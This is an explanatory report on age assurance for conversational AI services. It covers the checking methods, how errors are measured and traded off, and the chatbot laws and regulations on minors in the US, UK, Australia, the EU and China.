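# Age assurance techniques for conversational AI services

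## What age assurance is and how its mistakes are counted

Age assurance is any method an online service uses to establish or estimate a user's age. An online wine shop only needs to know that a customer is old enough to buy, but a chatbot operator often wants more detail, because it can answer the same question differently for a child of 12, a teenager of 16 and an adult. An age at which treatment changes is called an *age line*. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, reports that all five operators draw a line at 13 in their privacy policies. Google makes an exception for Gemini accounts that a parent supervises. Other lines fall at 16 or 18, some set by law and the rest by company policy.

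Those five chatbots are general assistants, which people use for homework, recipes, code, advice and much else. A *companion app* is a service whose main use is open-ended conversation with an AI character. The best known is Character.AI, where anyone can create a character for others to talk to. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that its owner markets it as "AI that feels alive". The two categories overlap, since people also practise languages on Character.AI and some grow attached to general assistants. The distinction still matters because an operator can block certain topics for young users and leave them with a working assistant, but removing open-ended conversation from a companion app removes its main use.

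Checking users' ages became urgent for both kinds of service in 2025. A growing number of families were suing after teenagers had died by suicide or gone through mental health crises. The teenagers had become emotionally attached to chatbots from Character.AI and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. The US Federal Trade Commission asked seven chatbot providers how they protect children. Then, on October 29, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 and limit it to two hours a day until then, as Fortune (2025) reported. It also announced a new age-assurance system, which it needed because the ban would have little effect if a 15-year-old could enter a false year of birth.

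### Four families of method

The nearest thing to an agreed vocabulary is the international standard ISO/IEC 27566-1, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025). ISO published this first edition in December 2025 and lists it as current and free of charge. The International Telecommunication Union's twin text, *Age assurance systems* (2026), has been in force since April 2026. Two further parts of the ISO/IEC standard, on methods and on measuring performance, are still in development, according to the Age Verification Providers Association's *ISO/IEC 27566-1*.

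*Self-declaration* means that the user states an age or date of birth and nothing checks it. The online safety group Internet Matters found that a new user can open a Character.AI account by entering an age between 13 and 17, with no further test. Self-declaration is not one of the three age assurance methods that ISO defines. It can form part of a larger system, but ISO classes any system that relies on it alone as ineffective for controlling access to anything age-restricted.

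*Age verification* establishes age from an authoritative record, such as a passport or a bank's customer file. Calculating age from a date of birth is trivial, so the main task is to check that the document is genuine, unexpired and unrevoked, and that it belongs to the person presenting it. Character.AI may ask for an identity document when a less intrusive check leaves a user's age unclear.

In *facial age estimation*, software estimates a person's age from an image of their face without identifying them. On Character.AI, users who want open-ended conversation first take a selfie, and other methods follow until the result is good enough. ISO calls this sequence *successive validation*.

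*Age prediction* uses a model to infer a user's age group from account behaviour and conversations, with no action required from the user. OpenAI says its model for ChatGPT uses signals including how long an account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The model estimates whether the account belongs to someone under 18.

Sources classify this last method, the analysis of behaviour, in two different ways. ISO counts it as *estimation*, alongside the analysis of faces and voices, and keeps *inference* for verified facts that imply an age, such as holding a credit card that banks issue only to adults. *Unpacking Age Assurance* (2026), an overview from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), and *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, by Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), put user activity under inference instead. The term "age verification"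 is used even more loosely: *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, a review of 85 publications by Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026), found it applied to document checks, algorithmic estimates, self-reported ages and bare access rules. A buyer therefore learns very little from a vendor's offer of "age verification" without knowing what evidence the vendor uses.

### What is particular to conversation

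People mention things to chatbots that can hint at their age, such as a teacher, a shift at work, a mortgage or a curfew. For the audit of five chatbots, researchers wrote prompts in the style of children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11 and ran 1,050 experiments between December 2025 and January 2026. Some prompts stated the age ("i am 9 years old"), while others only hinted at it, such as a misspelt sum from a supposed five-year-old. When asked to guess the user's age, the chatbots were right 93% to 99% of the time on the explicit prompts. Their accuracy was far lower on the hints, though it rose from 19% to 42% as a chat went on. None of the chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child. The prompts were invented, so the percentages may not hold for real children, but the finding that chatbots recognised children without acting on it does not depend on those percentages.

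Hints about age are hard to use because they may concern somebody else. A mother may ask for help with her child's fractions homework, and a man of 40 may write at length about being bullied at school. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats tying each hint to the person now speaking as a central difficulty. Young children add another complication because they tend to talk to AI systems rather than type. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three language models that accept audio, using recordings of children under 13. The models classified the children as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses, depending on the model and the test.

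Some chatbots also answer people who have not signed in. These visitors have no account history or stated age, which removes most of the signals on OpenAI's list. Zhang and colleagues point out that chatbots embedded in other companies' apps often have the same problem, with only the current conversation available for estimating age.

The third peculiarity is that a chatbot operator can keep a user and change the answers or features, whereas ISO describes an effective system as one that leads a service to grant or refuse access. ChatGPT moves users it predicts are under 18 into a more protected experience, and Character.AI closes conversations to teenagers but leaves them its videos and scenes. This makes mistakes less serious, because an adult whom ChatGPT wrongly places with the teenagers still has a working assistant and can restore full access with a selfie. It may also make mistakes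 harder to see, because someone who gets slightly more guarded answers might never realise that their age was predicted wrongly, and so would not appeal.

### Two mistakes and one threshold

Every method can make two kinds of mistake. A *missed minor* is a user under the age line whom the system treats as an adult. A *flagged adult* is an adult whom the system treats as a minor. The *threshold* is the score or estimated age at which the system switches from one treatment to the other. Engineers can change the threshold quickly, unlike the age line, which is set by law or policy.

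Suppose 100 people use a chatbot, 20 of them under 18, and a prediction model scores each person from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be a minor. The two groups' scores overlap because some adults write like teenagers and some teenagers write like adults. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Treat as a minor at a score of | Missed minors (of 20) | Flagged adults (of 80) | Users placed correctly (of 100) |
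|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 9 | 2 | 89 |
| 50 or more | 5 | 8 | 87 |
| 20 or more | 1 | 24 | 75 |

If the operator moves from the setting in the top row to the one in the bottom row, it catches eight more minors but also restricts 22 more adults. No setting gets rid of both errors, and the operator needs a better model or a second check to do that.

Measurements of real systems show the same trade-off. In a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested six commercial prototypes on about eleven million photographs. They let a person through only if the software estimated their age at or above a "challenge age" set some years over the legal age, and counted everyone else as needing another check. For the algorithm from ROC, an American developer, raising the challenge age from 22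 to 25 cut the share of minors let through from 13.1% to 3.0%, but raised the share of adults sent to another check from 4.9% to 9.9%. These figures are for a legal age of 18 and photographs from immigration offices. The prototypes date from 2023 and are no guide to how well today's products perform.

### "False positive" has two opposite meanings

Researchers usually call the two mistakes false positives and false negatives, but a "positive" is whatever the test is meant to detect, so a careless reader can get a result backwards. In facial testing, a positive is a person who is old enough, so Hanaoka and colleagues count a false positive when a minor passes as old enough. ISO follows the same convention. In minor detection, a false positive is an adult whom the system flags as a minor.

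Zhang and colleagues tested their system on 1,665 synthetic Chinese dialogues, half written as minors and half as adults, with no speaker stating an age outright. The precision and recall they report imply that it missed about 80 of the 833 minors and flagged about 52 of the 832 adults. Its false positive rate is therefore about 6% by the convention of their field, which counts flagged adults, and nearly 10% by ISO's, which counts missed minors. The terms "missed minor" and "flagged adult" avoid this ambiguity. Readers of a vendor's false positive rate need to know which of the two it counts.

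### Why one figure hides the errors at 16 and 17

A single accuracy figure, the percentage of all results that are correct, can hide how many minors a system misses. In the table above, the most accurate setting misses nearly half of them. An operator that checked nobody and treated all 100 users as adults would classify 80 correctly, more than the strictest setting does. ISO's wording somewhat encourages reliance on this figure, since a provider *shall* state its classification accuracy but only *should* report the two error rates.

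The mix of ages in a test can make a system look even more accurate. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 people in a test are either small children or adults over 30, and the system classifies all of them correctly. The other 50 are 16 or 17, and it classifies half of them as adults. Its accuracy is still 97.5%, because most of the cases were easy and the ones that an age limit of 18 exists to settle have little effect on the total.

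In practice, errors do become more common as users' ages approach 18. At a challenge age of 25, ROC's prototype let through 2.0% of 14-year-olds, 3.7% of 15-year-olds, 6.3% of 16-year-olds and 10.3% of 17-year-olds. The 9.9% of adults sent on to another check is an average across ages 18 to 71, and most of those adults look nothing like teenagers. Among 18-year-olds alone, the figure was about 86%. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that a test set with the wrong balance of ages gives unrepresentative results, and advise matching the test set, year by year, to the ages of the people who will use the service.

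Text seems to have hard cases too, though the evidence is more limited. Zhang and colleagues asked 50 adults to judge 40 of their dialogues. The adults were right 83.4% of the time on the easy dialogues, but only 54.8% of the time on the five that the researchers had classed as boundary cases, which is slightly better than chance.

Makers of facial age estimation often quote another average, the *mean absolute error*. It is the average size, in years, of the gap between estimated and true age:

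MAE = (1/N) × Σ |estimated age − true age|

where N is the number of people tested. The vertical bars discard the direction of each error, and direction is what decides whether a minor gets through. Imagine one system that judges every 17-year-old to be 15 and another that judges every 17-year-old to be 19. Both have a mean absolute error of two years. With a threshold of 18, the first misses no one and the second misses all of them.

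Hanaoka and colleagues use mean absolute error as their main measure of age estimation, but call it inappropriate for checking whether someone is over an age limit, because it does not count large overestimates. For example, in their tests on the immigration-office photographs, Neurotechnology's prototype had a smaller mean absolute error than Yoti's for people aged 18 to 24 (3.7 years against 4.1). But at a challenge age of 25, it let through 35% of 17-year-olds, compared with 11% for Yoti's.

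## Deciding whom to check and how certain to be

The error rates of an age check mean little until the operator has decided what the check is for. The operator has to decide which age threshold to use, what changes for users below it, whether to check everyone or only users who seem young, and how to treat users whose age it does not know. Legislators have begun to decide some of these questions for chatbots, mostly since late 2025, and in quite different ways.

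### Exclusion or a teen version

Anthropic excludes minors. It requires every user to register, analyses activity for signs that someone is under 18 and disables the accounts it identifies, according to Koh (2026) in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, a news analysis for Singapore's *Straits Times*. OpenAI and Google allow teenagers but restrict how the chatbot behaves with them. Google, for example, does not let Gemini claim to be a person or play a harmful character when a registered user is under 18. Character.AI withholds only open-ended chat from minors.

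Whether an operator excludes minors or gives them a teen version affects how much harm a mistake does. An adult whom Anthropic wrongly excludes loses the whole service until they prove their age, which is worse than being placed in ChatGPT's teen version. An operator with a decent teen version can therefore set a strict threshold and accept that it will flag many adults. An operator that excludes minors has to be more certain of each decision, which usually means asking for stronger evidence. A missed minor gets the adult version either way, so the safety of that version matters under both policies.

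In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have prohibited companion chatbots for children if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of certain behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which the Legislature reprinted, he called such interactions abhorrent but refused to "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". Hardly any operator can show that a language model is incapable of saying something harmful, so a rule about foreseeable capability comes close to excluding children.

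The replacement is SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media had been pursuing a ballot measure, which they halted, and a California Assembly analysis describes the bill as building on that measure's framework.

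Adam's Law lets operators exclude children, but most of its text describes a teen version. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines a child as anyone under 18. If an operator admits children, the default settings must prevent the chatbot from drawing on earlier conversations, sending push notifications or letting a child chat for more than an hour at a stretch or two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child quick access to a crisis line.

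The rules also make a less strict distinction at age 16. Parents must be able to switch off access for a younger child, while older teenagers may return to stored conversations as long as the operator does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile. An operator that wants to follow these rules needs to know more about a user's age than whether they are an adult.

The law's definition of "operator" gives companies an incentive to exclude children. A company that does so must still establish users' ages and publish how it does this, but it avoids most of the other duties, including the teen settings and the risk assessment. The American Innovators Network argued that a parallel bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to a second California Assembly analysis. If that is right, some small companies may exclude children because it is cheaper, and teenagers would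 lose access to services that the veto was meant to keep open to them. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego objected instead that the bill did not protect children enough.

### "Actual knowledge" and the user of unknown age

The oldest American rule that applies to chatbots, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, requires an operator to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The duty covers services directed to children, but it covers a general service only if the operator has *actual knowledge* that a particular user is under 13. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) notes that Congress has tried and failed to pass newer children's privacy legislation. The Federal Trade Commission recently amended its COPPA Rule but kept the actual knowledge test for general services.

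Suppose an 11-year-old girl signs up for a chatbot. If she enters her real date of birth, the operator has actual knowledge that she is a child. If she claims to be 20, it probably does not, and COPPA does not require a general-audience service to investigate. Whether the operator has actual knowledge is much less clear if she then mentions her fifth-grade teacher and a model scores her as probably a child. The actual-knowledge test therefore gives operators a reason not to examine users' ages closely. This matters for chatbots because they can often recognise a child from what the child types, as the audit of five assistants found.

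California's first chatbot law, SB 243, uses the same test but sets the age threshold at 18. It took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human, maintain a protocol for mental health crises and give minors extra protections, such as blocking sexual content and prompting breaks. The extra protections apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, so an operator that never asks users' ages could comply with most of SB 243 without treating any user as a minor.

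Adam's Law deletes those knowledge-based provisions and gives operators a choice. They can determine each user's age, starting with the age bracket that a phone's operating system or app store supplies, or they can give every user the protections meant for children. Under the second option, the restrictive default settings stay in place unless the operator has actual knowledge that the user is *not* a child. Under COPPA and SB 243, by contrast, an operator that knows nothing about a user's age owes that user no special protection.

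An app can avoid checking ages only while its customers accept the child settings. Anyone who wants to talk for three hours, or wants the chatbot to remember last week's conversation, will have to show that they are an adult, even if they are 40. Applying the child settings to everyone is attractive for a homework helper but close to useless for a companion app whose customers pay for memory and long conversations. Most of the law's duties towards children start on July 1, 2027.

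Other states have divided along similar lines. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted eleven states with such laws in June 2026, and *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) reports that Hawaii's governor has since signed another. *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (MultiState, 2026) sorts the protections for minors by what triggers them. Some states require age assurance first, some impose duties when an operator knows, or should reasonably believe, that a user is a minor, and others protect all users, so no age check is needed. The second approach closes part of the gap in COPPA because operators cannot ignore obvious signs that a user is a child, but they can still dispute which signs are obvious.

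Laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. By November 2026, the Forum had counted nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states that year. A federal executive order opposes such state laws, but JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* points out that only Congress or a federal court can override them. A company that serves the whole country therefore has to meet several tests, and applying the strictest one everywhere may be simplest.

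### The GUARD Act

The best-known federal proposal, the GUARD Act, would require an age check for every user of an AI companion. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously at the end of April 2026, and it was still waiting for a Senate vote in late June, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026). The paper comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank and one of the bill's main critics.

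Medill (2026), a news service run by Northwestern University's journalism school, described the bill as requiring all chatbots to verify age. The substitute text, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), is narrower and requires accounts and age checks only for "AI companions", which no one under 18 could use. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment. On that day, operators would freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. Operators would also run this check on new users and repeat it periodically. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $250,000.

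A typed date of birth would not be enough. The text accepts government identification, a bank's or card issuer's record, and an operating system's or app store's record if it derives from identification. It also accepts any other "commercially reasonable" method that can determine whether a user is an adult. Facial age estimation, and perhaps age prediction, might qualify under that last clause, but the text names neither. An operator that relied on either would risk the Attorney General or the courts deciding that it does not provide "reasonable certainty".

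The bill's reach depends on its definition of an AI companion. The definition covers a chatbot that presents itself as a fictional character, which describes Character.AI well, and one that simulates an emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". A general assistant that comforts someone after a bereavement could plausibly fit. ITIF says the bill would keep children off chatbots entirely, while its sponsor, Senator Josh Hawley, denies that it bans them from chatbots. Under this definition, Hawley is right that children could still use a narrow homework tool, but ITIF may be right that they would lose access to a general assistant, unless its operator makes it less emotionally responsive to all users.

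Other bills would do less. The House passed a package of online safety measures in June 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate left its future unclear. In August a Senate committee advanced four measures of its own. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

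### Rules in Britain, Australia, the EU and China

Regulators outside the United States more often base their rules on the type of content than on whether a chatbot provides it. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required the services it covers to keep under-18s away from pornography and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. If a service allows such material, it must use age assurance that is "highly effective". Ofcom, the regulator, judges this by technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness, and sets no minimum percentage. Its January 2025 guidance lists photo-ID matching, facial age estimation, open banking and credit card checks among the methods that can qualify, and rules out self-declaration.

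The Act covers only some chatbots. In an open letter of November 2024, Ofcom explained that it applies where users can share the chatbots they create, where a tool searches several websites, or where a tool can generate pornography. It does not cover a chatbot that only talks to one person and does none of these things. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but these are separate from a duty to check ages.

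Australia's codes, which eSafety registered in September 2025 and which took effect in March 2026, explicitly cover AI companions. An operator whose companion chatbot can produce sexually explicit or self-harm material must establish that a user is at least 18 before giving them access to that material. The codes allow methods including identity documents, facial age estimation and credit cards, but not a user's unsupported statement of their age.

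The European Commission uses its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors to judge whether online platforms meet their duties under the Digital Services Act, though the guidelines are not binding. They recommend age verification for pornography and gambling and accept age estimation where the risk is lower. The Act defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public. This definition fits a social network with a built-in chatbot better than a private conversation with an assistant.

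The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. Under the draft, an operator that suspects a user is a minor must switch them to a mode for minors and offer a way to appeal, and a guardian must consent before a minor can use a service for emotional companionship. The draft thus favours protection when a user's age is in doubt but lets adults correct a mistake afterwards, which places the burden only on adults whom the system flags.

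| Rule | Age line | Main duty | Ways of establishing age | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA (US) | 13 | Parental consent before collecting a known child's data | None prescribed for general services | In force |
| SB 243 (California) | 18 | Crisis protocol for all; extra protections for known minors | None prescribed | In force since January 2026; Adam's Law deletes the duties that depend on knowledge |
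| Adam's Law (California) | 18, with some differences at 16 | Determine age or protect everyone; exclude children or give them a restricted version | Device or app store signal first | Signed September 2026; most duties towards children start July 2027 |
| GUARD Act (US) | 18 | Check every AI companion account and exclude minors | Identification, records based on it, or another "commercially reasonable" method | Passed Senate committee April 2026 |
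| Online Safety Act (UK) | 18 | Keep minors from pornography and from suicide, self-harm and eating disorder material | Any "highly effective" method | In force; covers some chatbots |
| Industry codes (Australia) | 18 | Check age before giving access to sexual or self-harm material | Several, but not self-declaration alone | In force since March 2026 |
| Commission guidelines (EU) | 18 for the highest risks | Match the check to the platform's risk | Verification for high risk, estimation for lower | Published July 2025; not binding |
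| Rules on human-like AI (China) | 18 | Mode for minors; guardian's consent for emotional companionship | Operator must identify suspected minors | Draft published December 2025 |

### The dispute over mandatory checks

Supporters of mandatory checks argue that voluntary protection misses too many children. OpenAI's safeguards for teenagers apply to users who say they are under 18 or whom its model classifies as minors, but Koh notes that registration is optional, as it is for Gemini. Koh argues that users will move to whichever chatbot has the fewest restrictions unless checks are consistent. Lim Sun Sun, a communication professor at Singapore Management University, told Koh that mandatory checks would make AI companies take more responsibility for young users. In the Senate, Hawley argued for mandatory checks by sharing testimony from victims' families.

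The claim that self-declared ages are unreliable is well supported, and ISO's standard reflects it. This is a reason to seek further evidence of age, but it does not show that every adult must supply it. An operator can use age prediction on all accounts and require proof of age only from users who appear young. Whether that is good enough depends on how many minors the prediction misses.

A uniform law would stop teenagers from moving between the large companies that obey it, but it would do little about services abroad that ignore it or models that people run on their own computers. Migration is therefore a weaker argument for such a law than it first appears. Some teenagers who lose a moderated chatbot would presumably switch to an unmoderated one, and I know of no good estimate of how many.

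Koh recounts the case of Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 and had become obsessed with a character on Character.AI before he killed himself in 2024. Adam Raine had used ChatGPT, a general assistant. The two cases suggest different remedies. A working ban on companion apps might have kept Setzer away from the character. Raine's case concerns the kind of product that most legislators want teenagers to keep, so the chatbot's response to a suicidal user matters more there than who can log in. The GUARD Act partly reflects this difference, as it would separately make it an offence to offer any chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it pushes minors towards suicide. Such cases show how severe the harm can be, but not how common it is or how much of it an age check would prevent.

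Critics reply that mandates burden every adult. This is true of the GUARD Act, at least for AI companions. In the earlier example of 100 users, 80 adults would have to prove their age so that the operator could exclude 20 minors. It is less true of Adam's Law, under which many adults would not have to do anything because their phone supplies an age bracket. Most adults also don't have to do anything when an operator uses a prediction model, but the model analyses their conversations, and some people may mind that more than showing a card once.

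ITIF also argues that accurate methods such as ID checks threaten privacy, while many other methods are easy for young people to evade. Both points have merit, but they mostly apply to different methods. They show a trade-off between privacy and reliability, not that every check is worthless. The GUARD Act would limit what data operators collect, require them to encrypt it and forbid them to share or sell it. These rules would reduce the damage from a leak of identity documents, but a leak could still happen.

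The worry about private speech is stronger for chatbots than for most websites, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts. Someone who has just uploaded a passport may well say less. ITIF does not measure this effect, so its size is uncertain. ITIF also predicts that the GUARD Act would probably fail a First Amendment challenge. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), however, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify age, reasoning that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them. Most conversations with companion chatbots are not obscene even for minors, so the ruling supports a law about sexual role-play much more than a ban on chatbots that respond to emotional disclosures.

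The objection that mandates cut teenagers off from useful tools applies to laws that exclude them. ITIF says that companions can serve young people as tutors, coaches or a place to practise social skills, and that most young people do not confuse them with friends, though its article gives no evidence for the second claim. Its criticism that the GUARD Act leaves parents no way to consent is better supported. Adam's Law largely avoids both objections because it allows teenagers access and lets parents adjust the settings. However, the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes a federal bill built around parental control, as Mullin (2026) explains in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

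*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), published by ITIF, proposes an alternative: a "child flag" that parents would switch on once, when setting up a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if it was on. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbots would collect no extra personal data. But the flag is optional, and a child whose parents never set it, or who borrows an adult's laptop, would be treated as an adult. The plan works best for children whose parents already supervise them. It would be a good first layer but a poor substitute for an age check where the danger is serious.

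### Matching the check to the risk

Much of this dispute becomes easier to resolve if the strength of the check varies with what it protects. California's AB 2246, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, writes this idea into law for online services that children are likely to use. A service that estimates ages must do so with a "reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks", as quoted in Orrick's *Age Appropriate Design Code Act*. A stronger check catches more minors, but it costs more money, collects more sensitive data or stops more adults. These drawbacks are hard to justify for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but much easier to justify for sexual role-play, where a missed minor is directly exposed to the harm and an adult can reasonably expect an age check.

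An operator can also require an age check only for risky features, rather than for the whole service. If a general assistant asks for proof of age only when someone requests explicit material, most adults never have to provide it. This is less useful on a companion app, where the conversation itself is the feature that worries regulators, so nearly everyone would have to pass the check on the first day.

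The main difficulty is that a conversation can become risky in any feature. A teenager may open a chatbot for help with an essay and an hour later write about wanting to die. An age check on an "adult" feature would not help, and if the safeguards depended on predicted age, a wrong prediction could make things worse. That is a good reason to give some protections to everyone. Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University, suggested to Koh that youth safety filters should be the default for all users. Filtering every topic this way would frustrate many adults, but filtering only suicide and self-harm would inconvenience them little. The crisis protocol required by California's SB 243 already covers users of any age, and Adam's Law leaves it in place.

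Another weakness of a flexible standard is that operators assess their own risk and have a commercial reason to find it low. A fixed list like the GUARD Act's is easier to enforce, though it may require heavy checks for fairly harmless products. Adam's Law is meant to limit self-serving assessments through independent audits, and the Attorney General can demand the audit reports.

An operator has almost no evidence of age for visitors who have not signed in. It can require an account, as Anthropic does, and lose some casual users, or it can give all these visitors the teen version and reserve the adult version for those who sign in and pass an age check. Giving signed-out visitors the adult version is hard to defend if the operator restricts the same content for teenagers it recognises, since a teenager could remove the restriction by signing out.

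## Asking for a date of birth, and age signals from phones and app stores

A service that requires an account can ask users their age. ISO recognises that the answer is too weak to control access to restricted material by itself, but it is very easy to collect, and users lie less often when asked in certain ways.

### How to ask

Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff guidance recommends that services separating children under 13 from older users ask for age with a neutral form. Such a form lets people enter any month and year of birth. It does not default to a date that would make them 13 or older, or warn that under-13s will miss some features, because either would reveal which answer passes. A tick box reading "I am over 12 years old" has the same fault, according to older FTC guidance quoted in Law Stack Exchange's *Is asking a website user their age the same as asking their birthdate*.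 Staff also reject using a maths problem instead, since many younger children can solve hard ones and some older users can't. The guidance gives no figures on how many lies a neutral form prevents.

eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* requires a neutral age question only from "mixed audience" services, which are aimed partly but not mainly at children. Most general assistants fall outside that group. They still have a reason to ask neutrally, because FTC staff say a general service that does so may rely on the answer even if it is false. The service can no longer rely on the answer once the operator learns that a particular user is under 13.

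A chatbot's refusals can undermine a neutral date-of-birth form. If they explain that only adults can have the full answer, and the settings page lets anyone edit their date of birth, a 14-year-old can enter an earlier date to get it. But if refusals never mention age, adults flagged as minors might never find out. It is probably better to tell users about the restriction and ask for stronger evidence than a new date before lifting it.

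Services also need to prevent a quick second try. FTC staff recommend a technical barrier, such as a cookie, that stops a child from pressing the back button and entering an older age. Meta had a stricter barrier in 2024, according to eSafety's *Behind the screen* (2025). Anyone who entered an under-13 date on Facebook or Instagram got a generic error message, and two such attempts in a row blocked registration for 12 hours. A child can get around these barriers by clearing the cookie, switching devices or waiting out the 12 hours. Once an account exists, though, the operator can keep the date of birth that was first entered.

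The first date of birth a user enters is worth keeping. A 14-year-old may gain a lot by claiming to be 18, while an adult gains almost nothing from a chatbot by claiming to be 14. An answer below the age limit is therefore good evidence that the user is underage, apart from the occasional typo, but an answer above it is weak evidence that they are old enough. After a minimum age of 16 took effect in Australia on December 10, 2025, some social media platforms gave too little weight to declared ages under 16. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that their messages encouraged users who had already declared such an age to attempt an age check. In some cases platforms let children repeat the same check until the result was 16 or over.

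### How many children give a false age

The best direct measurements come from Britain. In August 2024, 22% of children aged 8 to 17 with a profile on at least one of the platforms studied had a profile age of 18 or over, as did 20% of those aged 8 to 15, according to Biometric Update's *Kids are bypassing weak age assurance measure in droves*. The figures come from an Ofcom survey that recruits children through the polling company YouGov and aims for at least 1,500 per wave, according to Ofcom's *Children's online user ages wave 4 technical report*.

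Ofcom's estimate of 22% is a minimum. A 2022 pilot put the share at a third, but Ofcom's *Children's user ages 2024 wave 3 chart pack* notes that the questionnaire changed in 2023 to allow for children who had since corrected their profile age, so the drop does not prove that children became more honest. The estimate also predates large-scale age checks by British services. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* counted over 69 million checks at 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Ofcom has cancelled the fifth wave of the survey, and *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5* calls the method "no longer feasible" now that Ofcom's children's codes apply.

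Some of these children may never have meant to pose as adults. Suppose a girl of 8 wants an account on a service with a minimum age of 13, so she enters a birth date five years before her real one. When she is 13, her profile will list her as 18, and an operator that relies on the date of birth she gave at sign-up will treat her as an adult.

In September 2024, Australia's eSafety surveyed children about eight social media services with a minimum age of 13. Kidscreen's *Aussie kids are easily bypassing social media age limits* (2025) reports that the sample included 1,049 children aged 8 to 12. Among those who had used the services that year, 36% had their own account, although some of these may have been YouTube accounts supervised by a parent, which the rules allow. Every service that asked for a date of birth at sign-up accepted the answer without checking it. Only 10% of the account holders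 said a service had closed an account of theirs that year because they were too young.

eSafety asked again in March and April 2026, after the new minimum age of 16 took effect. The results cover 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents, as Internet Retailing reports. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) found that the share with an account on a restricted platform had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%. Of the reasons that children gave for still having one, the most common was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age (50.2%), while 37.1% said they had listed their age as 16 or above. A larger YouGov survey of 1,500 Australians aged 13 to 15 points the same way: Biometric Update's *Survey shows social media firms ignoring Australia’s minimum age law* says that most had got around age checks simply by lying.

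These surveys all concern social media, so they are only a rough guide to chatbots. A 15-year-old may see little reason to lie about their age to a general assistant, since it still helps with homework if they tell the truth. The same teenager has a much stronger reason to lie to a companion app that shuts out minors.

### What a declared age is still good for

If at least 22% of children had an adult profile, at most 78% did not. Even allowing for the difference between social media and chatbots, asking for a month and year of birth probably identifies a large share of minors, without a selfie, document or analysis of private conversations. An operator can put these users in the teen version immediately and save its more intrusive checks for people who say they are adults.

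Declared ages also help to build models that predict age. These models learn from accounts labelled as minors or adults, and a large service has millions of accounts with a stated age. However, most of the errors in these labels are minors labelled as adults. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that 22% of those minors claim to be adults. The 156 "minor" labels are nearly all correct, but the 844 "adult" labels include 44 minors. These 44 accounts belong to the teenagers the service most needs to identify, and training on them teaches the model to classify some teenage behaviour as adult.

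The same labels distort test results. A perfect model would flag all 200 minors, but if it were scored against declared ages, it would appear to have wrongly flagged 44 adults. Tuning the model to remove those "errors" would make it worse. So at least the final test needs ages from a more reliable source than the sign-up form.

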